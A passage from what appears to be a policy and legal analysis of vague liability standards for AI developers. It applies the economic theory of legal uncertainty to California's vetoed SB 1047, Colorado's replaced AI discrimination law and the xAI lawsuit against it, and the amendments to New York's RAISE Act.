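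The incentive to take too much care grows with the harm that remains after sensible precautions. If moderate care had cut the risk to 0.1%, it would have cost the developer 3.15 in total, and paying 6 for heavy care would not have been worthwhile. A duty should therefore cause less excessive care when good precautions almost eliminate the danger than when much of the danger remains.

The amount a company pays when it falls just short also matters. In the example, it pays for the whole accident. Calfee and Craswell show that if a company had to pay only for the extra harm its shortfall caused, with no penalty on top, uncertainty would never lead to too much care. Even with losses tripled as before, that change would cut the developer's expected cost of moderate care from 9 to at most 5.4, which is less than the 6 that heavy care costs before any liability. But courts sometimes make a company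 pay for the whole accident when care only changes the odds of one, because nobody can say whether better testing would have prevented the one that happened.

A court's errors usually don't cancel out, even if it is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell work through a case in which the possible standards are spread evenly around the best level of care, and companies still take too much care or too little. They also find that risk aversion strengthens the push towards too much care, because a risk-averse company will pay more than the average loss to avoid a bad verdict.

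*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested the theory in a laboratory by varying how unpredictable a legal threshold was. Participants were too cautious when the threshold varied a little and too reckless when it varied a lot, as the theory predicts. Even slight variation also made individual choices erratic, which the theory does not predict. The participants chose a position on a sliding scale that displayed the payoffs, but an AI developer has no such display and may have no good estimate of the odds.

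### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

Kaplow's 1992 article compares the costs of precise rules and vague standards to explain why legislators ever choose vagueness, given how badly it can distort behaviour. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to decide the right answer in advance, but it is then easier to follow and enforce. A standard is easier to write, but everyone who has to obey it must pay for advice about what a court would decide, and courts must work out the answer in each dispute. Rules are therefore better for conduct that is common and similar each time, while standards are better for rare or varied conduct, where lawmakers would waste effort answering questions that seldom arise.

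Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year writing detailed testing rules and keeping them current, while a vague duty adds $500,000 in legal advice and disputes to each release. The rules are cheaper if developers release more than twenty models a year. If the law covers only a handful of frontier companies, they might release fewer than that, and frequent changes in the technology would raise the cost of updating the rules. If the law also covers thousands of people who publish small models, the number of releases would be far above twenty. Those people mostly need to know whether the law applies to them, and a rule can settle that cheaply.

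Courts can clarify a standard over time, as they did for careful driving, but only if they have cases to decide. With luck, a duty to prevent catastrophes will produce very few cases. Each developer would then keep paying for predictions about a question no court had answered. This weakens the case for a standard even when there are few developers.

Kaplow also argues that people are less likely to learn what a standard requires than what a rule requires, because learning it costs more. A company that can afford good legal advice may come close to what a court would require, while one that can't will guess.

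### Which kinds of uncertainty hurt a company

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, examine whether legal uncertainty makes companies worse off, which is a separate question from whether it changes their behaviour. They assume that companies care only about average profit, and find that vague law still hurts those companies if officials concentrate on the worst violations or if penalties rise with the size of the violation.

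One example is a livestock business that must not be a "significant contributor" of water pollution. If it captures 50% of its waste and the regulator is certain to require 50%, the business is safe. If the regulator is as likely to settle on 30% as on 70%, the average requirement is unchanged, but the business is 20 points short half the time and gets no offsetting reward when it is 20 points over. If the possible requirements spread to 10% and 90%, it is 40 points short half the time, which makes enforcement more likely. In this setting, more uncertainty always costs the business money, even after it adjusts how much waste it captures.

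Other kinds of uncertainty are harmless to such a company. If it doesn't know whether the fine will be 100 or 500, and each is equally likely, it treats the fine as 300. It can use the average in the same way when it doesn't know how often inspectors will come. So a state that wants companies to be uncertain would do less damage by keeping its inspection rate secret than by making the duty vague.

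Uncertainty can even help a company that needs permission in advance. If a cautious regulator approves only proposals that clearly exceed the requirement, a proposal of middling quality succeeds only when the requirement is very low. Vaguer law makes both very low and very high requirements more likely, but the very high ones don't hurt a company that would have been refused anyway.

As supporting evidence, Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey in which the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses whether they would pay more tax in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three quarters said yes. Their answers did not commit them to paying, but it is hard to explain why large companies would say this if vagueness usually works in their favour.

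In *Regulating emerging technologies*, Gonzalez Torres (2026) studied how the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted. She found that smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while the larger and more influential developers often preferred uncertainty. Her explanation is that nobody knew the relevant facts, but officials treated the large developers as experts, which gave those developers some control over the facts that would later decide legal questions. The business in the livestock example has no such influence over what the regulator will consider significant. If the largest developers' own practice becomes the measure of reasonable care, vagueness is much less of a burden for them than for everyone else.

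Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, finds that companies tend to take more compliant positions and make more money when legal uncertainty is reduced. He adds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can counter this effect by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still ambiguous.

### The case for leaving the line blurred

Calfee and Craswell assume that all companies have the same costs, so a single level of care is right for everybody. In practice, a laboratory with its own biosecurity team can test for dangerous capabilities far more cheaply than a start-up that has to hire consultants. Ideally the laboratory would do more than the start-up, but a court may not know what testing costs either of them. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* that a vague standard can solve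 part of this problem, because companies act on what they know about their own costs.

In theory, when a duty is clear and set at the right level for a company with average costs of taking care, nearly every company takes the same level of care, even if a different level would suit it better. A company whose costs are a quarter of the average should take twice the required care, but it stops at the requirement because it gains nothing by going further. A company whose costs are three times the average should take a little over half the required care, but it still complies because that is cheaper than paying for its accidents.

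An unclear legal line changes companies' incentives through what Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call the smoothing channel. When a company can't be sure that it has done enough, each further precaution still gives it some protection. Companies that can take precautions cheaply therefore take more of them, while companies with high costs take fewer. In their simulation, a little uncertainty makes matters worse because companies mostly just exceed the expected standard. More uncertainty lowers total costs almost to the ideal level, but a great deal of it weakens every company's incentive to take precautions.

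Their other mechanism is the projection channel, in which a company that doesn't know what "reasonable" means guesses partly from its own situation. If it finds testing cheap, it will assume others do too and expect the law to require a lot. If it finds testing expensive, it will expect the law to require less. These guesses misstate the law, but they push each company towards the level of care that suits its own costs.

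This is also a reply to Kaplow, who pointed out that a standard is often cruder in practice than a detailed rule because a court deciding one dispute has little reason to consider every complication. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci agree but argue that even a crude standard can lead different companies to behave differently, without the cost of writing a detailed rule.

The argument has limits that matter for AI. Under a standard aimed at "abnormally dangerous" activity, the most dangerous companies could underestimate their legal exposure, because each company judges what is normal partly by its own conduct. A company may also persuade itself that whatever suits it is reasonable. In the published version of the article, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026) state that uncertainty worsens incentives for companies with moderate costs and improves them for companies with very low or very high costs, so the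 overall effect depends on the mix of companies. Nobody has measured that mix among AI developers.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, makes a related argument about whether companies should act at all. Under a perfectly clear threshold, every company just below it goes ahead and every company just above it stops, regardless of how much each would gain. If the threshold is blurred, companies on both sides risk a penalty, so those with little to gain drop out and those with much to gain go ahead. This sorts companies by how valuable the activity is to them, which the regulator could not have found out directly.

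Lang counts a company's own benefits and the harm it does to others, but not large benefits to strangers, which are the main argument for giving a model away. In the worked example, the free model was worth a total of 45 but only 5 to its maker, so Lang's screen would treat it as barely worth having. Blurring the threshold would tend to remove free models and keep profitable ones, whatever their value to the public.

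### Which developers fit which theory

The largest companies fit the assumptions of the basic model fairly well. They can pay substantial damages, they employ people to estimate risks, and an attorney general has good reason to pursue them. They also keep much of the value of an AI model they sell. A vague duty should therefore lead them to spend more on testing and lawyers, but rarely to cancel an important commercial product. The free models they publish alongside their products are much easier to give up. The prediction is weaker for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what any company can pay, and a company has no financial reason to worry about the excess.

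That problem arises at much lower levels of harm for a start-up. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), an article about AI tools that provide legal help, notes that early-stage companies with limited funds often supply these tools, and that a company will disregard liability beyond its assets. In the worked example, a company worth 20 could lose at most 20, so taking no care would cost it 2 on average, less than the 3 that moderate testing costs. It would release the model untested whether the duty was vague or clear, as would any company worth less than 30. Clearer wording would not help here, but compulsory insurance or inspection before release might.

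A volunteer may have few assets too, but she has no company to absorb the loss. If she publishes a model under her own name, she could lose her savings in a lawsuit, and she can't spread that risk over other projects. Risk aversion, which Calfee and Craswell treat as an addition to their model, could determine whether she publishes. She is also unlikely to pay for legal advice on something that earns her nothing, so her guess about the law may be far too pessimistic, or she may never think about it.

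Universities and research institutes are most like the developer that withheld its free model. They have enough money to be worth suing, so they can't ignore a judgment as a start-up might. But a researcher who publishes a model's weights may gain only a paper and some citations, while most of the value goes to people who download the model. The university's lawyers, who may have to approve the release, get none of that value and would have to deal with any lawsuit.

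## How did developers react to the wording of California's SB 1047?

In theory, the largest companies can cope with a vague duty, while people who give models away will try to avoid it. California came close to testing that prediction in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of very expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes. Its key words changed several times between March and August, and companies, investors and members of Congress wrote letters about one version or another. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so nobody had to obey it, and the letters show only what people wanted or feared.

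### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable care"

The March draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and models likely to perform about as well. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone create a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it couldn't, it had to add safeguards. Either way, it had to follow "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and any standards that relevant experts generally recognised.

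The committee's staff found the bill's wording "arguably overly vague" and noted that many of its definitions relied on reasonableness. Wiener told them he had left the guidance open on purpose because nobody could yet list all the right precautions.

A later draft replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", as the marked changes in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* show. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June version, which by then covered only models whose computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill required each developer to write a safety and security protocol that gave reasonable assurance against producing a model with an "unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Critical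 harms included mass casualties from certain weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

On 15 August Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm. Assurance concerns how confident a developer can be in the result, while care concerns what it did, so a company that tested diligently but still couldn't vouch for its model might meet only the care standard.

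The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), listed four factors that a court could consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

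The factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that scored well on all of them could still lose.

The phrase "unreasonable risk" stayed in every draft, and the August changes did little to clarify it. One clause of the final bill barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause did not mention the developer's care or knowledge, and the four factors did not apply to it. A developer that tested carefully but missed a danger might have met its duty of care and still broken this clause. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, as in negligence cases, but the text did not require that.

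The word "materially" was also new in August, and it narrowed the duty. Calvin explained that the original developer would not be responsible if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. Another August change widened the duty. The June text had excluded harm from any information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, but the final bill excluded it only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. Calvin therefore expected the bill to cover a bioweapon that someone made from a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. Neither change settled how much help counted as material, which is hard to judge when a model saves an expert a few weeks.

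### Complaints about an unclear line

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case that the bill was vague. It had an obvious interest, since it managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones. In its letter of 2 August, when the bill still required "reasonable assurance", the firm objected that the only guidance on that phrase was that it did not mean certainty. It argued that courts might clarify the bill over time, but that until they did, the uncertainty would have a "chilling effect" on developers just when AI development mattered most. This argument closely matches the legal theory of chilling. The August amendments, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", answered only part of it, because "reasonable care" has a long history in court but no court had applied it to a frontier model.

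Another of a16z's examples was much weaker. The firm complained that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs" and "influence", and could therefore cover ordinary tools. But the developer's duties applied only to models above the thresholds for computing power and cost, and ordinary tools such as spreadsheets would have fallen far below them.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research laboratory Answer.AI and created a widely used open-source library for training models, had objected in April in a personal submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He called the definition of a covered model "extremely broad" and warned that researchers might censor themselves for fear of triggering the law by accident. He had a point about the March draft, in which a cheap model could qualify by performing as well as an expensive one. The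 $100 million floor removed that problem.

In the same month, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the duty to report safety incidents vague. The final bill still gave developers 72 hours to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. The deadline was precise, but an engineer would have had to judge whether some odd behaviour had raised the risk of such a harm.

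Even after the August amendments, NetChoice's coalition letter, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), complained that it was unclear which models the bill covered. That complaint is hard to accept for the bill's first years, when the thresholds would have been set numbers. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million floor.

Supporters answered that developers already owed reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that the bill mostly clarified what ordinary tort law already required. It judged that changing "assurance" to "care" had probably made the duty less rigorous and the law more certain. The newsletter Accountable AI's *SB 1047* conceded that there were no bright lines and defended the flexible standard for that reason. It said developers had to act as a normal organisation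 would when facing risks of the same size, but did not have to guarantee safety.

a16z disputed the point about tort law. It argued that contracts govern most software, and that courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract. This is true of a customer who loses money. It is no help against strangers whom a weapon injures, because they have no contract with the developer, and they were the bill's main concern. The reply from tort law is sound on this point, although it doesn't cover the state's new power to sue.

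### Complaints about punishment

Some of the alarm about the bill's vagueness was really about its penalties. Until August, the bill would have required a company officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, including the company's assessment of the harms its model might reasonably cause. a16z argued that no one could make such a statement precisely, and that lawyers would tell start-ups to list every risk they could think of. Brookings replied that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. The August amendments removed the reference to perjury anyway.

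The fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million and then $30 million. Until August, the bill would have let the state seek fines even if nothing had gone wrong. After that, it allowed them only if the violation caused death, injury or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

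Even sympathetic readers misdescribed the bill's limits on enforcement. thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that a fine required a critical harm, but under the bill's text one injury could have been enough. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent, but the bill let the attorney general ask a court to order a stop to any violation, even without any harm. Calvin replied that California courts grant such orders only when there is a threat of irreparable injury.

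### Demands that open developers could not meet

Some critics objected that developers of open models could not do what the bill required, however clearly it was written. The best-known example was the "full shutdown" provision. The June text's definition covered modified or copied models only if the developer controlled them, but it listed "a covered model" without that limit. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, said this would kill open-source AI, since nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded. Brookings found the wording too ambiguous to call her claim a clear misrepresentation. The August text added the missing limit, "controlled by a developer", which fully resolved the objection.

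The June text made the original developer responsible for a modified copy of its model until someone had fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original model to be covered. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that any developer could make a model safe across such a wide range of fine-tuning. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begin to change a model's behaviour.

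In August Wiener amended the bill so that nobody would become a developer under it by fine-tuning a model for less than $10 million. a16z had complained that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of how much it cost. It was right that the June text set no minimum cost, but wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The $10 million minimum protected start-ups and hobbyists, though the original developer remained responsible for what they might do with its model.

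SB 1047's wording left unclear whether developers were responsible for cheap modifications of their models. The final text defined one kind of derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheaper fine-tuned copies, although commentators for and against the bill assumed that the original developer was responsible for them.

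Ben Brooks ran public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its open image generator. Even after these amendments, Brooks (2024) predicted in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that "few, if any, developers" would release open models, because a jury would decide what the "hazy" standards meant, and only at trial. He overstated the duty in places. He wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million of losses, but the bill required only reasonable care. He also described a duty to trace a model's actions back to it, without mentioning that it applied only "to the extent reasonably possible".

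Brooks's main worry, that the bill would discourage open release, still holds after those corrections, and Brookings partly conceded it. Researchers had shown that the safeguards on a leading open model could be removed in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A reasonable developer knows this, so a jury might decide that releasing the weights of a dangerous model was careless whatever safeguards it had. Brookings accepted that the bill made open release harder in this way, unless tort law already did. Supporters wanted this deterrence for models that could help cause mass casualties, but Brooks feared that developers would also withhold harmless models because they could not be sure of proving them harmless.

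The reactions reflected a disagreement about what kind of thing a model is. Howard compared models to word processors and web browsers, whose makers can't ensure that nobody uses them for harm. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor in AI start-ups, likewise argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications rather than the general technology. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, agreed that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, but argued that a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. This argument is strong for models that run on the developer's own servers but weaker for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can undo the training.

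### Anthropic's proposal to wait for the harm

In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless Wiener amended it. Its main objection was to the timing of enforcement rather than the bill's wording. Under "pre-harm enforcement", the state could sue a developer for failing to meet standards that nobody had yet worked out. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and they found "many ambiguities" the first time they applied it to a product. That experience gave the company reason to doubt that a new state agency could enforce a better plan.

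Anthropic proposed that every covered developer should have to publish a safety protocol, but that the state should not decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against developers that had no protocol, violated or lied about the one they had, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If weaknesses in a developer's protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if a criminal was the immediate cause.

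Anthropic wanted an open standard rather than a clear rule. Courts would apply it only after a disaster, using the industry's own practice as evidence of what was reasonable. This suited Anthropic, which already had a safety policy and could expect to influence best practice. But as with other liability for catastrophes, the damage may exceed what the developer can pay. Anthropic told sceptics that they could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, at their own peril, but much of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people.

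Wiener adopted many of its requests.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Enforce only narrowly before harm | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible for any violation |
| Treat the quality of the protocol as evidence of reasonable care | Adopted, as one of four factors |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Adopted, with some of its powers moved to an existing agency |
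| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Count fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater | $10 million floor adopted, alongside the computing threshold |
| Delete the catch-all for other grave harms | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not adopted; 72 hours kept |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |

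In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version. The company now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, and expected the burden on companies like itself to be feasible. Its remaining doubts were partly about wording, because auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill every year, including the language about reasonable care, before any harm had occurred. Auditors would have no more guidance than a jury on what counts as reasonable care, and less freedom in judging it.

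### What the letters can and cannot show

Anthropic's reaction is useful evidence because the company judged the bill both before and after its wording changed. But the fines, the agency and the perjury clause changed in the same week as "reasonable assurance", so Anthropic's change of mind isn't enough to tell how much the wording alone mattered.

The members of Congress who opposed the bill still opposed it after it was amended. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter of 7 August in which Zoe Lofgren, their senior member and a Californian, objected that the bill relied on safety guidance that did not yet exist. She expected that liability for other people's misuse would lead developers to stop releasing open models. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote twelve days later that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity", but that the bill would still push developers towards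 closed models. They also thought that the federal government should handle the subject. Their continued opposition suggests that unclear wording was not their main objection.

After August, a large developer of closed models was mostly satisfied, while advocates of open models were not. That fits the theory, in which whoever gives a model away bears the liability and keeps little of the benefit. Self-interest could also explain it, since Stability AI published open models, a16z invested in companies that did, and Anthropic sold access to closed ones.

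None of these opponents named a developer that had cancelled a release or left California because of SB 1047. Lofgren and a16z pointed to Europe, where Meta had decided not to release an advanced model, and a16z added that Apple was holding back AI features there. Those companies were reacting to different laws. According to the article a16z cited, Apple was holding back because of the European Union's "big tech law", which deals with competition. The firm's examples of companies leaving California, such as Tesla and HP, dated from 2020 and 2021.

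Developers had almost no releases to cancel, so the lack of cancellations doesn't prove that their fears were unfounded. In June 2024, the Assembly committee's staff estimated that a covered model would need about ten times the computing power of any existing model. Fines would have applied only to violations from January 2026 onward. A developer worried about the bill could wait for the governor's decision before changing any plans.

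Leaving California might not have exempted developers from the bill either. Wiener maintained that it would reach developers outside the state, while a16z argued that California had no power to regulate them, so they could escape the bill by moving. Accountable AI doubted that the largest laboratories would pull back at all, given the billions they were spending, and noted that social media companies had kept their business models in Europe despite heavy sanctions.

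Researchers were divided too. A group at Caltech opposed the bill and called the level of confidence it demanded "virtually impossible", although the text at the time expressly did not require certainty. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, told the governor that the burdens on open-source development "would chill innovation". Because people choose whether to sign such letters, we can't tell from them what share of researchers or founders would have changed their plans. Measuring that would take a survey of a representative sample, with questions that separated the effect of the wording from that of the fines.

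### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from California among those who had urged a veto.

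In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Newsom did not mention vagueness, reasonable care or open models.

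In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". The following year he signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and contains no general duty of reasonable care.

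The threshold he criticised was one of the clearest provisions in the bill, because a developer could tell whether the law covered it by adding up its computing costs. If the legislature had followed his advice and regulated systems by their actual risks, someone would have had to judge how risky each system was before its developer knew whether the law applied, and small developers would have been in doubt along with large ones.

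## Why did Colorado and New York drop their open-ended duties, and are such duties returning?

Newsom's veto kept California's duty from becoming law. Governors in Colorado and New York signed open-ended duties, but legislators removed them before anyone had to comply. In 2026, members of Congress began drafting new open-ended duties.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado became the first state with a comprehensive AI law when Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, according to the law firm summary *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, 2026). The law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophes. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision about a person or was a substantial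 factor in one. These included decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). If a bank used AI to screen loan applicants, both the bank and the system's developer would have owed the duty.

Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a court had counted each applicant separately, a system that wrongly rejected 1,000 people could have cost a company $20 million.

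The law also had more specific requirements, such as yearly impact assessments, notices to consumers and reports to the attorney general of known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. It gave some protection to firms that followed a recognised standard. But a developer could do all of this and still not know how much discrimination a careful company would prevent. Suppose a lending model turns down one ethnic group more often than another because the first group has lower incomes on average. The developer could narrow the gap by giving up a little accuracy in predicting who will repay, but it would have to guess how much to give up.

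Polis and other state leaders began calling for changes immediately after the bill became law. The legislature tried twice to rewrite it, without success. In an August 2025 special session, several competing bills failed, and lawmakers only postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis set up a working group that October. The group published a replacement on 17 March 2026, and the legislature passed it almost word for word in May.

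### xAI's lawsuit and the agreed pause

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which summarises the case and reproduces the docket, counts six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the law would force it to make its chatbot, Grok, promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, in breach of the First Amendment. It also objected that the law reached companies outside Colorado, and that it treated people unequally by exempting discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

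According to Mealey's, in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, xAI argued that the law "fails to adequately define essential terms", and singled out "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". It added that this "invites arbitrary enforcement", because only the attorney general could enforce the law. xAI was relying on both reasons Justice Marshall gave in *Grayned* for refusing to enforce vague laws. But the terms it singled out concern which systems the law covered and what counted as discrimination, so a ruling on them might have settled little about duties of reasonable care in general.

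The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) notes that the department's complaint rested on equal protection, and that the intervention fitted the Trump administration's wider campaign against state AI laws. The department argued that fear of liability would lead businesses to adjust their systems to remove statistical gaps between groups, even where no court had found the gaps unlawful. These businesses would be excessively cautious, like the developer in the worked example who pays for heavy testing mainly to avoid blame. But the department used this argument to claim that the law was discriminatory, rather than that it was vague.

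Three days later a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that they pointed to the chance that legislators would soon replace the law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), Chung gave practical reasons for agreeing, such as saving both sides the cost of litigation, and did not consider whether the law was vague or otherwise unconstitutional.

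Under the order, the attorney general may not start an investigation or enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The pause protects every company and also covers any replacement law the legislature passed in the same session. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file its request. By mid-November 2026 it had not filed one, and the court had granted no relief beyond the agreed pause.

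The working group had published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't explain the content of the replacement. The lawsuit and the Justice Department may each have put pressure on the legislature to act, but Polis had wanted changes for two years.

### What Colorado enacted instead

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes no duty of reasonable care, requires no impact assessments and does not mention algorithmic discrimination, which it leaves to existing anti-discrimination law. It mainly requires businesses to notify people when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about them, and to allow them a human review of a bad outcome.

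Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe this as a change from vague standards to "bright-line rules". Much of the law fits that description, but some of the uncertainty has moved from what the duty requires to who is covered. A bank now has to decide whether a credit score that its loan officers look at, and sometimes ignore, materially influences their decisions. The legislature evidently expected the problem, since it suggested that the attorney general write rules with "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". A company unsure whether the law covers it can give the notice anyway, which costs far less than redesigning a model.

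Developers gained the most from a change in liability. Under the new law, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for. If a landlord uses a general-purpose model to reject tenants, in breach of the developer's terms, the developer should not be liable. A developer who gives a model away no longer has to predict every use by strangers. The change leaves rejected tenants worse off, because they can hold only the landlord liable, even if the developer knew that landlords often used its model this way.

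Until 2030 the law also gives businesses 60 days to correct a violation before they face civil penalties, although the attorney general can seek a court order without waiting. This makes the remaining vagueness less risky for businesses, because one that misreads the law can fix its mistake before it is penalized. It also gives careless businesses less reason to look for mistakes before the state finds them.

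The original law may still have changed some companies' behaviour. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks many had probably adopted procedures in anticipation of the June 2026 start date and now have to decide whether to keep them. Its estimate isn't based on a count. A survey of which procedures survived could show what companies had done only for fear of the duty.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

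New York's law came closer to SB 1047. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or a model's autonomous conduct.

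The harm was therefore fairly definite, and most of the uncertainty was about what counted as "unreasonable". If a developer's tests suggested a one in 10,000 chance that its model would help cause such a disaster, the ban's wording didn't settle whether that risk was too high or how much the model's benefits should count against it.

Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, and she signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. They could have answered her objection by defining the ban's vague term, for example by listing the test results that make a release unreasonable, or by deleting the ban. The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, deleted it. The act also made many other changes, mostly to match California's SB 53.

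| | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Published plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
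| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $5 million of computing on one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |

### Publish a plan and follow it

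SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, known in the statute as a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators, protects its systems and responds to incidents. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report serious incidents on time. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

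A duty to follow a safety framework is neither a rule nor a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the developer writes most of the content. If a company promises in its framework to test for biological weapons risks before every release and then skips the tests, the state can prove a violation with the company's own document. A violation is much harder to prove if the company promises testing only "where appropriate". A developer can therefore make its duty clearer or vaguer by how it writes the framework.

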